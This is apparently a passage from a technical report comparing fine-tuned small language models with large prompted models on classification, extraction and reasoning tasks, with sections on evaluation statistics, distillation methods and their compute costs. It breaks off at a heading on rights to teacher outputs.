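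The company learns more by giving both models the same 500 messages and comparing their answers one by one. Suppose both are right on 436, both are wrong on 34, only the large model is right on 17, and only the small model is right on 13. The large model leads by (17 − 13) / 500 = 0.8 points. Only the 30 disagreements add uncertainty, so the standard error is √30 / 500, or 1.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to +2.9. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons and explains how to correct for related questions, such as several about one document. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging over repeated answers to each question cuts the paired standard error on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

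McNemar's test, the usual choice for paired results, checks whether the disagreements split more unevenly than chance would explain. A split of 17 to 13 does not, but a non-significant result is no evidence that the models match, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out. To show a match, the company has to decide before the test how large a loss it would accept, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies within that margin. The example passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 2. With a separate sample for each model, the interval would run from −2.9 to +4.5 points and fail at both margins. If the company only needs to know that the small model is not worse by more than the margin, it can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only the end of the interval where the small model does worse.

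Fixing the accuracy margin in advance stops anyone from choosing 3 points after seeing a gap of 2.9. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points and advises a smaller margin where errors are expensive. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 points on 542 programming tasks. A margin of 2 points allows up to 20 extra errors in 1,000 requests. Replacing the most expensive hosted model saves about $14 on 1,000 requests of the size used earlier. If the replacement makes all 20 extra errors, the company gains only if they cost it less than about 70 cents each.

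A test needs many items to show that two models match within a narrow margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison in which two versions of a model differed on 17.7% of the items. Showing a match within 2 points would have taken 2,730 items, nearly three times as many as the test had.

### Two comparisons from 2024

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Land*, fine-tuned ten open models with 2.5 to 8.5 billion parameters on each of 31 tasks. Of the 310 resulting models, 224 scored higher than GPT-4. The best small model for each task averaged 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.661 for GPT-4. These best models beat GPT-4 on 24 tasks, tied on one and lost on six. The largest losses were in Python programming (0.43 against 0.83) and multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (0.59 against 0.77).

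The design favoured the small models in two ways. Zhao and colleagues picked the best of ten models using the same test items whose scores they report, so luck inflates the winner's score. This matters for narrow wins, two of which were by 0.8 points. They also gave GPT-4 only a plain instruction and at most one example. On school mathematics, GPT-4 scored 37% and the best tuned model 57%, but OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gives 92% for the same benchmark, with worked examples in the prompt. Zhao's team kept the prompts simple to treat all models alike, but a company would use whichever prompt works best.

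*Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compares fine-tuned models of 125 to 435 million parameters with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both prompted without examples. The table shows each model's accuracy, and the last column shows the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

| Task | Best tuned model | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Commonest label |
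|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of news about the US economy | 92% | 87% | 86% | 73% |
| Tweets for or against Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court | 94% | 58% | 61% | 50% |
| Anger in German political texts | 89% | 20% | 15% | 71% |
| Nationalist parties' positions on the EU | 92% | 38% | 26% | 83% |

Only the first row looks like a fair test. The prompt for the tweets asks about the attitude "towards the given text" and doesn't mention Kavanaugh. On anger, which has two labels, Claude scored 15%, while random guessing would get about 50%. Reversing all its answers would give 85%, so the likeliest explanation is that the two labels were swapped somewhere in the evaluation. The prompt for the last task asks about demands to leave the EU, but the human coders put 83% of the items in a middle category that covers criticism of EU policies and calls for reform. A model that followed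 the prompt literally would label many of those items neutral.

On economic news, where the prompt does fit the task, the best tuned models scored five points higher than GPT-4 after being trained on fewer than 1,200 examples. The test set had only 200 items, so the lead is uncertain by about four points either way. Accuracy levelled off after 200 to 500 labelled examples, which is a more useful finding for companies.

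### Recent comparisons on classification and extraction

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o as the large models. Both received the list of permitted labels and, in half of the set-ups, examples of each category. The small models were BERT and two relatives, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, all with well under a billion parameters. Scores are F1, averaged over the categories. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

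| Task | Training examples | Best tuned model | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| Short phrases, positive or negative (SST-2) | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| News by topic, 4 categories (AG News) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories (DBPedia) | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best prompted model on all four tasks. On the short phrases, its accuracy and BERT's differ by 0.04 points. With 10,103 test items, the uncertainty is about 0.6 points even without pairing the two models' results by item, so the models match to within a point. Claude's lead on film reviews is much larger than chance would explain. BERT-type models read at most 512 tokens, so they may have missed the end of the longest reviews.

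The small models beat the large ones most clearly on news topics, probably because they learned the annotators' habits. Thousands of labelled articles show how the annotators separated business from technology news, but a prompt that only names the four categories does not. Adding a few examples to the prompt did not make up for this, and it lowered Claude's score by 0.8 points. A company that sorts messages by its own rules can benefit from training a small model for the same reason, though it could also write the rules into a large model's prompt.

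The tuned models also answered faster on the three tasks where they matched or beat the prompted ones, typically taking 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds or more. Film reviews are longer, and RoBERTa, the most accurate tuned model on them, took 0.62 seconds on two CPU cores, while GPT-4o took 0.34. RoBERTa was still cheaper, at $33 per million reviews compared with at least $843.

Small models win by larger margins on extraction. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tested whether models can name the relation between two marked items in a sentence, such as a person and a birthplace. They fine-tuned five models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200,000 examples and compared them with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best small model scored higher than both large models on all seven benchmarks of general text. Across those benchmarks,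 GPT-5.4 had an average F1 of 0.69 and Claude one of 0.66, while Llama 3.2 3B reached 0.84 and the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B came within a point of that, at 0.83.

The two small models were given two examples in each prompt and the large ones none, but a version of Llama without examples still averaged 0.82. RoBERTa, which has 125 million parameters and cannot generate text, scored 0.83, so the lead comes from training on the task rather than from anything particular to newer small models.

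On two benchmarks of literary text, the best small model led GPT-5.4 by 26 points on average, but part of that lead is an artefact of how one benchmark was labelled. GPT-4o wrote the labels, so the tuned models learned its labelling patterns and any model that labelled differently lost points. On that benchmark, the small model scored 0.75 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.32. On the other, which has human labels, they scored 0.92 and 0.83. About 23% of the human-labelled benchmark's test sentences also appear in its training data, but removing them lowered both scores by about a point and left the gap unchanged.

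GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning, its default setting, and an answer counted only if it matched the expected label exactly. On the literary texts, 13% of its answers were not permitted labels. A company could remove many such errors by restricting the output format. The comparison therefore measures GPT-5.4's accuracy with a short prompt and default settings, which is lower than the model can achieve.

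Across these two studies, tuned small models matched or beat the large ones on 12 of 13 benchmarks. That share can't be generalised to companies' tasks, because the benchmarks are public and most have far more labelled data than a company has. OpenAI and Anthropic have also since replaced all the large models tested.

Smaller studies had similar results. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), BERT classified sentences from German climate news better than a large model, even though the large model was given eight examples and the full article and BERT was given only one preceding sentence as context. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 96% for RoBERTa and 83% for GPT-3.5 on sorting survey answers at Walmart into 16 categories, but GPT-3.5 was years out of date when the paper appeared.

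An easily quoted result from Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) deserves little weight. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, they report that a tuned model with 350 million parameters passed 77.6% of a test of calls to outside software, while ChatGPT passed 26%. ChatGPT also judged the answers, and nobody ran the calls. ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had tuned on the same benchmark's training data, passed only 30% in this comparison. Task training therefore can't explain the gap, and a difference in set-up or scoring is more plausible. Jhandi and colleagues doubt that the result extends beyond this benchmark.

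### Where general models won

The best-known contrary result comes from medicine. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) used prompting alone to raise GPT-4's score on medical licensing questions to 90.2%, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. For each question, their program added similar solved questions to the prompt, along with reasoning GPT-4 had written for them. It then submitted the question several times with the answer options in different orders and took the most common answer.

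Med-PaLM 2 was also a large model, so this result concerns specialisation rather than size. The method also used the benchmark's labelled training questions and made several calls per answer, so a company that copied it would still need labelled data and would pay several times as much per answer.

Results in finance are similar. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of financial and general text. On questions that required arithmetic on company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT scored slightly higher than GPT-4 at finding names in financial agreements, 61 to 57, but a far simpler statistical model trained on that task scored 83.

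BloombergGPT was trained on a large amount of financial text, but not specifically for these tasks. Christou and Tsoumakas tested the difference between domain and task training directly. They trained Llama 3.2 3B further on about 80 million tokens of literary text before fine-tuning it on labelled relations, and the extra literary training changed its scores by at most 0.2 points. The gains came from the labelled examples. Training on an industry's text is therefore a weaker reason to expect a small model to match a large general one than training on the task itself.

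Current large models also keep a lead on tasks broader than choosing a label. Claude models, for example, led NVIDIA's voice-agent model by 6.5 points and the local home-automation model by 20 points on code.

The output format a developer requests can change a large model's score by more than most of these gaps. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra each gained 10.6 points on a test of tool use by writing their calls as program code instead of JSON, a structured data format. But across 14 models, the same change lowered scores by an average of 14.1 points on requests that needed several calls at once. In a comparison that tries only one format, a low score may therefore reflect the format rather than a lack of ability.

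### Does a larger model always do better?

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* describes the main theoretical objection to the claim that small models can match large ones on narrow tasks. The objection is that a large model will always outperform a small one of the same generation on any language task, however narrow, for two reasons. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between model size and performance, predict that models with more parameters perform better. Large models may also have a "semantic hub", a shared internal representation that combines meaning across languages and kinds of data and that small models have no room for.

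The objection is mostly right that larger models do better when both sizes are treated the same way. In *LoRA Land*, tuned models with about 7 billion parameters beat tuned models with about 2 billion on 29 of 31 tasks. On the programming tasks in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters under otherwise matched conditions raised scores by at least 5.2 points.

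Larger tuned models are not always more accurate than smaller ones. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters performed comparably to those with 7 billion, although a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model beat a 1.3-billion one on every measure. Christou and Tsoumakas found that increasing Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters raised scores by 3.7 points on average (interval 0.9 to 6.7), but brought no gain for models tuned only on general text. Once a small model is close to the best score the labels allow, a larger one can improve on it only slightly.

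The first of Belcak and colleagues' four replies is that scaling-law studies keep the architecture fixed, while small models can gain from architectures designed for their size. They cite NVIDIA's Nemotron-H models with up to 9 billion parameters, which come close to conventional 30-billion-parameter models of the same generation. This is evidence against predicting quality from size alone. But developers can also use the better architecture in large models, as NVIDIA did in a 56-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, so it narrows the gap only until large models adopt it.

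Fine-tuning is a much stronger argument for small models. A company usually chooses between a small model it can tune and a large one it can only prompt, especially now that OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. The results on relation extraction and news topics show that tuning can outweigh a very large difference in size. The argument holds only if the company has labelled examples and the large model doesn't receive equivalent training. None of the studies above tuned its large commercial models, so they don't show how a small model would compare with a tuned large one.

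The third reply is that a small model needs less computation per token, so it can match a large model by reasoning for longer before it answers. The evidence for this is weak, because large models can reason too. Belcak and colleagues point to a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, that outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but neither of those models reasoned at length. DeepSeek-R1 itself, with 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics test, while the small model scored 55.5%. Reasoning can also cancel the energy saving, as Yang and Armour found.

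The last reply, on the semantic hub, is that agents break a complex job into simple steps, each of which needs little general understanding. This is plausible for steps such as choosing a label. The small models' success on literary relations, which are often only implied, suggests that tuning can work even where meaning is subtle. The home-automation results only partly support the reply, because the local model did well on four kinds of call but poorly on code. Some model also has to break the job down, which is often the hardest part, and every step in the chain has to be very reliable. Belcak and colleagues dismiss the hub as "too arcane" without evidence that small models lack nothing important, so their reply depends on how simple the steps are.

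### What equal averages can hide

Two models with the same overall accuracy can fail on different inputs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 messages are routine and 100 report dangerous faults. A small model classifies 95% of the routine messages and 50% of the fault reports correctly, while a large model classifies 90% and 95% correctly. Both score 90.5% overall, but the small model misses 50 dangerous faults and the large model misses five. A company can detect this difference by setting a minimum accuracy for each important category and including enough test items in each to measure it.

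Rare categories lowered the scores in the study by Christou and Tsoumakas. On the fiction benchmark with 137 kinds of relation, the best literary model scored 0.75 when every item had equal weight and 0.42 when every kind of relation had equal weight. Much of the drop came from labels outside the official list of 48, and removing them raised the second score to 0.68. GPT-5.4 did worse on both measures, so a large model isn't automatically better on rare inputs.

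Combining models that make different errors can also improve accuracy. At Walmart, Mathur and colleagues combined RoBERTa with GPT-3.5 and reached 97.5%, more than either model alone, at 4.4% of the cost of sending everything to GPT-3.5. Even two versions of one model can make different errors. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* examined 1,707 model-task pairs and found that the median share of items whose outcome changed was about five times the median change in accuracy. After a model is replaced, users may therefore find that requests that used to work now fail, even if average accuracy has changed little.

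Tuned models can be very sensitive to the form of the prompt. Christou and Tsoumakas trained some models with two examples in every prompt and then tested them without any. The average score fell from 0.78 to 0.37 for models below a billion parameters, and from 0.82 to 0.68 for 3-billion-parameter models. Another model scored zero because it wrote out its reasoning where the program required a label. A routine edit to a prompt could cause such a failure in production, so a company should repeat its accuracy test after every change.

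There is less evidence on how specialised models perform on data that differs from their training data. Christou and Tsoumakas tested their specialised models only on the kind of text they were trained on. The tuned models in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* improved on outside benchmarks, with gains of up to 25.8% in the precision of tool selection, about half the size of the largest gains on their own test set. Training on a varied set of tools evidently improved their tool selection more generally, but this does not show that a model trained on one company's forms would handle a new form.

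A small model that matches a large one on a standard test can still fail under deliberate attack. Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaced words in news articles with near-synonyms until a fine-tuned BERT changed its answer. Its accuracy on AG News fell from 94% to about 13%, though people still understood the texts. The attack had to query the model many times, so it matters most for spam or fraud filters, which attackers can probe. Large general models have a different weakness, which is that they can follow instructions planted in a message. A classifier that can only output one of five labels can still choose the wrong one, but an attacker cannot make it do anything else.

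The large model has its clearest advantage when the task changes. If the shop from the earlier example opens a repairs department, a developer can add one line to a prompt and test the result the same day. A tuned classifier has no label for repairs, so someone has to collect and label new examples, relabel old ones that now belong elsewhere, and retrain it. Adding the department to a tuned generative model's prompt may not be enough either. Christou and Tsoumakas found that their models scored 3.2 points higher without a list of permitted labels, which suggests that the models relied on the labels learned in training.

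Training takes only hours, so the delay depends mostly on how quickly examples arrive. Bucher and Martini estimate that a few hundred may be enough. A department that receives 50 messages a day would supply 200 in four days, while one that receives two a week would need almost two years. Hosted models can change too, because a provider may update or withdraw them. Valdes Gonzalez counts stability as an advantage of owning a small model, because its weights stay fixed until the company replaces them.

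## Distillation experiments

Distillation trains a small model, called the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. A company that lacks labelled examples can use the teacher to generate them. The company pays for the teacher during training and then runs only the student.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Suppose the shop's large model reads a message about a broken parcel and gives the returns department a score of 4, delivery 2 and billing 0. To turn these scores into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Distillation first divides every score by a number called the temperature, T:

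probability of an option = e^(its score / T) / (sum of e^(score / T) over all options)

| Department | Score | Ordinary label | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 4 | 100% | 87% | 67% |
| Delivery | 2 | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Billing | 0 | 0% | 2% | 9% |

The ordinary label marks returns as right and the other two departments as equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities also show that delivery is a much better second guess than billing. Training changes each of the student's scores in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the target. If the student starts at 33% for each department, training on the label lowers the delivery and billing scores equally. Training on the teacher's probabilities lowers the billing score 1.5 times as much as the delivery score at temperature 1, and 2.7 times as much at temperature 2. The student therefore learns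 from a single message that broken parcels are related to delivery.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, combine the teacher's probabilities with the correct label where one is known:

loss = w × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − w) × H(label, student at 1)

Here H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the target's, and w is the weight on imitating the teacher. Raising the temperature weakens the teacher's part of the training signal by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that part by T² to compensate. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the label than on the teacher.

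A language model has the same kind of loss at every token, with the whole vocabulary as the options, but high temperatures seem to help less for language models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got the best students at temperature 1, and leaving out the label made no significant difference.

### Experiments before reasoning models

Distillation predates language models. In 2006, Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil used large groups of models to label extra data, then trained a small network on each group's labels. The networks were roughly a thousand times smaller than the groups and performed almost as well.

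Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after distillation at temperature 20, while its teacher made 67. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the teacher's training included protection against overfitting that the small network's ordinary training lacked. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against choosing 3, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, so it must have learned their shape from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits.

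"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes distilling ten speech-recognition networks into one network the same size as each of the ten. The distilled network classified 60.8% of short sound segments correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten together and 58.9% for a single network trained in the ordinary way. It kept most of the gain in accuracy and needs a tenth of the computation to run.

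Sanh and colleagues at Hugging Face released DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT, in 2019. It has 66 million parameters instead of 110 million, and it kept 97% of BERT's score on a set of language tests while running 60% faster. In *Distilling Step-by-Step* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues used Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, to generate reasoning as well as answers. They trained a student model with 770 million parameters on both, using 80% of the available examples, and it beat PaLM on a test of logical inference. Generating the reasoning was a separate training task, so in use the student produced only the short answer.

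### Three methods and the access they need

Distillation methods differ in who writes the training text and in what the teacher has to reveal.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the teacher does | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Anyone | Reads the text and gives a probability for every possible next token | Weights, or all its probabilities |
| Training on the teacher's text | The teacher | Writes answers token by token | An ordinary API |
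| On-policy distillation | The student | Reads the student's text and gives the probability of each token in it | Weights, or an API that returns probabilities for submitted text |

Matching probabilities gives the student the most information per token, but the data take up a lot of storage. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so at 2 bytes each, the probabilities for one token take up 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 answers of 256 tokens, the total is 6.6 terabytes. Keeping the probabilities of only 16 tokens at each position reduces this to about 2.5 gigabytes. The student and teacher also normally need to split text into the same tokens.

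Most distillation of reasoning trains the student on the teacher's text rather than its probabilities. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) explains that hosted models often don't reveal their probabilities and that models from different families split text into tokens differently. The teacher's text costs more per token because the teacher has to decode it. The student also sees only situations that the teacher gets into. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no example of how to recover, and its errors can build up over a long answer.

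On-policy distillation avoids this problem by correcting the student's own text. The simplest version rewards each token by:

reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −2.3, so the student becomes less likely to choose that token in the same place. If the teacher gives it 80%, the reward is +0.5. The student, which is cheaper to run, generates the text, and the teacher only scores it, which uses the processor much more efficiently than generating text.

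This version also needs little memory. *Muted Distillation* (2026) uses it to train agents because a comparison over the whole vocabulary would not fit in memory. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. The single-token reward worked about as well as comparing up to 64 tokens in tests reported in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026).

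### The DeepSeek-R1 students and on-policy training

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, its 671-billion-parameter model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports their scores on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming.

| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
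| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o but scored 16 points lower on both science and programming. A company therefore can't assume that a student that does well on one kind of task has acquired the teacher's other abilities. No student with fewer than 10 billion parameters came close to the teacher on any of the three tests.

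DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its answers to problems are right. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 71.6 over four tests after distillation and 58.5 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that Mistral found a much smaller gap for a 24-billion-parameter model, 60.7 against 58.9. In both cases the distilled model benefits from a teacher that someone had already paid to train.

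On-policy distillation improved on these methods. The Qwen3 Technical Report compares it with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on text from teacher models and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. At $3 per GPU-hour, reinforcement learning would cost about $54,000 and distillation $5,400.

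In a replication described in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), an 8-billion-parameter student scored 60% after training on 400,000 of a teacher's answers. On-policy distillation on another 77,000 prompts raised its score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with the teacher's text alone would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 times as much computation, or 30 times as much if generating the teacher's answers is included. These estimates are extrapolated from a trend line, since nobody ran the 2-million-prompt version.

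*Lightning OPD*, a later method by Wu, Han and Cai, uses even less compute because it calculates the teacher's probabilities in advance, so the teacher doesn't have to run during training. Their 8-billion-parameter student reached 69.9% in 30 GPU-hours. The method works only if the same teacher also wrote the text for the student's earlier training.

### Distillation against ordinary training at equal compute

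These comparisons do not show whether a developer without a teacher model should train one. To study this, Busbridge and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters from scratch on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. They compared students that learned from a teacher's probabilities with models of the same size that learned from the text alone.

The total computation, in a simplified form of their formula, is:

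operations = 6 × N × D + 2 × M × D + 6 × M × E

N is the student's parameter count, M is the teacher's, D is the number of tokens the student trains on, and E is the number the teacher trained on. The first term covers training the student, the second covers running the teacher on the student's data, and the third covers training the teacher.

Distilling a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 1-billion-parameter student on 20 billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^20 operations for training the student and 2.8 × 10^20 for running the teacher on those tokens. With the same total compute, a developer could train the student without a teacher on 67 billion tokens. If the teacher first has to be trained on 140 billion tokens, that adds 5.9 × 10^21 operations, and the new total would be enough to train the student without a teacher on about a trillion tokens.

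Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's training budget is below a threshold. That threshold rises with the student's size, so the smallest students are the first to lose the benefit as the budget grows. With enough data, ordinary training always matches distillation. When the budget includes training a teacher for a single student, ordinary training gives the better model.

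A company that specialises an existing small model will usually meet both conditions, because it trains on millions of tokens rather than billions and can rent or download an existing teacher model. But the experiments measured how well models predict web text, so they support this conclusion only indirectly.

### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

The law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results has this form, with the constants and one of its factors described in words:

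student's error = teacher's error + difficulty of imitation × (A / N^a + B / D^b)^g

A better teacher lowers the first term but is harder to imitate, which raises the second. For a student of fixed size and training, improving the teacher beyond some point makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a very strong teacher may rely on subtle, multi-step reasoning that a small student can't absorb.

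The largest recent comparison of teacher models shows how much the choice of teacher matters. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teachers each solve 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five student models on each teacher's answers. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 3B student | 14B student |
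|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 91.1 | 29.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 66.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 74.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, 14B | 72.7 | 18.2 | 54.1 |

The 3-billion-parameter student learned most from an 8-billion-parameter teacher and did worse with one more than 80 times that size. The weakest teacher in the table, however, produced the worst students. Yang and colleagues found that the best training text was improbable overall for the student, but its individual tokens ranked fairly high among the student's predictions. A measure based on this finding predicted the ranking of teachers with an average correlation of 0.86, and a company can calculate it on a small sample before paying for a full set of the teacher's answers.

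In on-policy distillation, too, a small student can do worse with a larger teacher. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested 25 student–teacher pairs of Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. A student with 0.5 billion parameters peaked at 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. Students with 7 and 14 billion parameters kept improving as the teacher grew. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference of a point or two may be chance.

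A teacher's training, not just its size, can also affect how much a student improves. Li and colleagues tried two teachers on a 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. With a teacher of the same size that had since been trained with reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. A slightly stronger 7-billion-parameter teacher brought no improvement. DeepSeek had trained that teacher on the same R1 data as the student, so the student probably had little new to learn from it.

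Kajitsuka and colleagues doubt that the capacity gap should decide the choice of teacher. They compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters on 15 reasoning tasks, and distillation helped consistently on 11. Signs of the gap appeared in eight of those 11, but where one teacher was much better at the task, its students were at least as good as the other teacher's. The evidence for choosing the better teacher comes mainly from two tasks and mostly from single runs. Much of the stronger teacher's advantage came from solving more examples correctly, and a company could also get more correct examples by paying for more attempts from a weaker teacher.

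Another remedy is to change the teacher. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) first train the teacher to reason more like the student, and report that the resulting students score better on several reasoning tests. This method requires access to the teacher's weights. Most companies will find it simpler to try two or three teachers of different sizes on a small part of the data.

### Converting an agent to small models

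The procedure in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* for moving an agent's calls to small models, outlined earlier for its cost, has six steps:

1. Log every model call that doesn't serve the user interface directly, with its prompt, answer and tool calls. Encrypt the logs, restrict access to them, and remove information about where each call came from.
2. Once there are 10,000 to 100,000 examples, remove or mask personal and confidential data. Software can also paraphrase documents to disguise names and figures.
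3. Group similar calls automatically to find recurring tasks, such as recognising a customer's intention or extracting data.
4. Choose one or more small models for each task, based on their abilities, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each model on its task's examples, usually with a small adapter. Distillation from the large model is an option here.
6. Retrain the small models, and the router that chooses between them, as usage changes.

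At the earlier break-even volume of 504,000 requests a month, an agent collects 100,000 examples in about six days. A company whose agent takes a year to collect that many probably has too little traffic to justify its own model.

The logged answers can also serve as training texts, and the company has already paid for them. New answers from Claude Fable 5.2 would cost up to $1,434 for 100,000 short examples, as calculated earlier. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, the same number of examples would cost about $20,400 from Fable, if it revealed its full reasoning, and about $5,100 from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Asking for several attempts and keeping one correct answer multiplies these costs. Each pass of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the short examples takes about 2.6 hours on an H100 at 40% of its peak rate and costs about $8, so the teacher can cost hundreds of times as much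 as the student's training.

The procedure has no separate step for checking whether the small model needs training, or whether it is as accurate as the large one before replacing it. Kajitsuka and colleagues reran an earlier set of distillation experiments with Qwen2.5 students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and added the students' scores from before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the students worse at mathematics, most likely because Qwen2.5's developer had already trained them well on such problems. A company should therefore test the small model on the intended task before fine-tuning it, and again afterwards.

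Long agent tasks are harder to distil. Li and colleagues let a teacher take over a student's unfinished answers. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 the gap was only 2 points. By then the text has drifted far from anything the teacher would write, which probably also makes the teacher's judgement of single tokens less useful. Training worked best with answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 or more. These results favour dividing an agent's work into short, separate calls, as the procedure does.

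### Inherited errors and lost abilities

A student model learns the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers. Busbridge and colleagues warn that it inherits the teacher's bias even when the text it trains on is unbiased. Human labels used for fine-tuning also contain errors, but the labels are at least based on the company's rules. If a teacher sends all complaints about late refunds to the wrong department, the student will too, and a test scored against the teacher's answers will count those errors as correct.

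If the teacher is right on 95% of messages and the student agrees with it on 96%, the student's true accuracy could be anywhere from 91% to 99%, depending on which of the two is right when they disagree. The company's own staff need to label a few hundred messages to measure it. The company can also discard the teacher's wrong answers before training when a program can check them or the agent's log shows that the job failed.

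Training a model on one task can make it worse at others. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. Mixing in ordinary conversations limited the loss to 6 points, though the model learned less about the company. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher restored most of the lost ability to follow instructions. The final scores were 41% on the company questions and 83% on following instructions.

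Losing some ability to follow instructions hardly matters for a classifier that only outputs a department's name, but it matters more for a small model whose instructions change. Adapters don't fully prevent this loss. In the same experiments, training with an adapter taught the model less about the company and still made it worse at following instructions.

### Rights to a teacher's outputs

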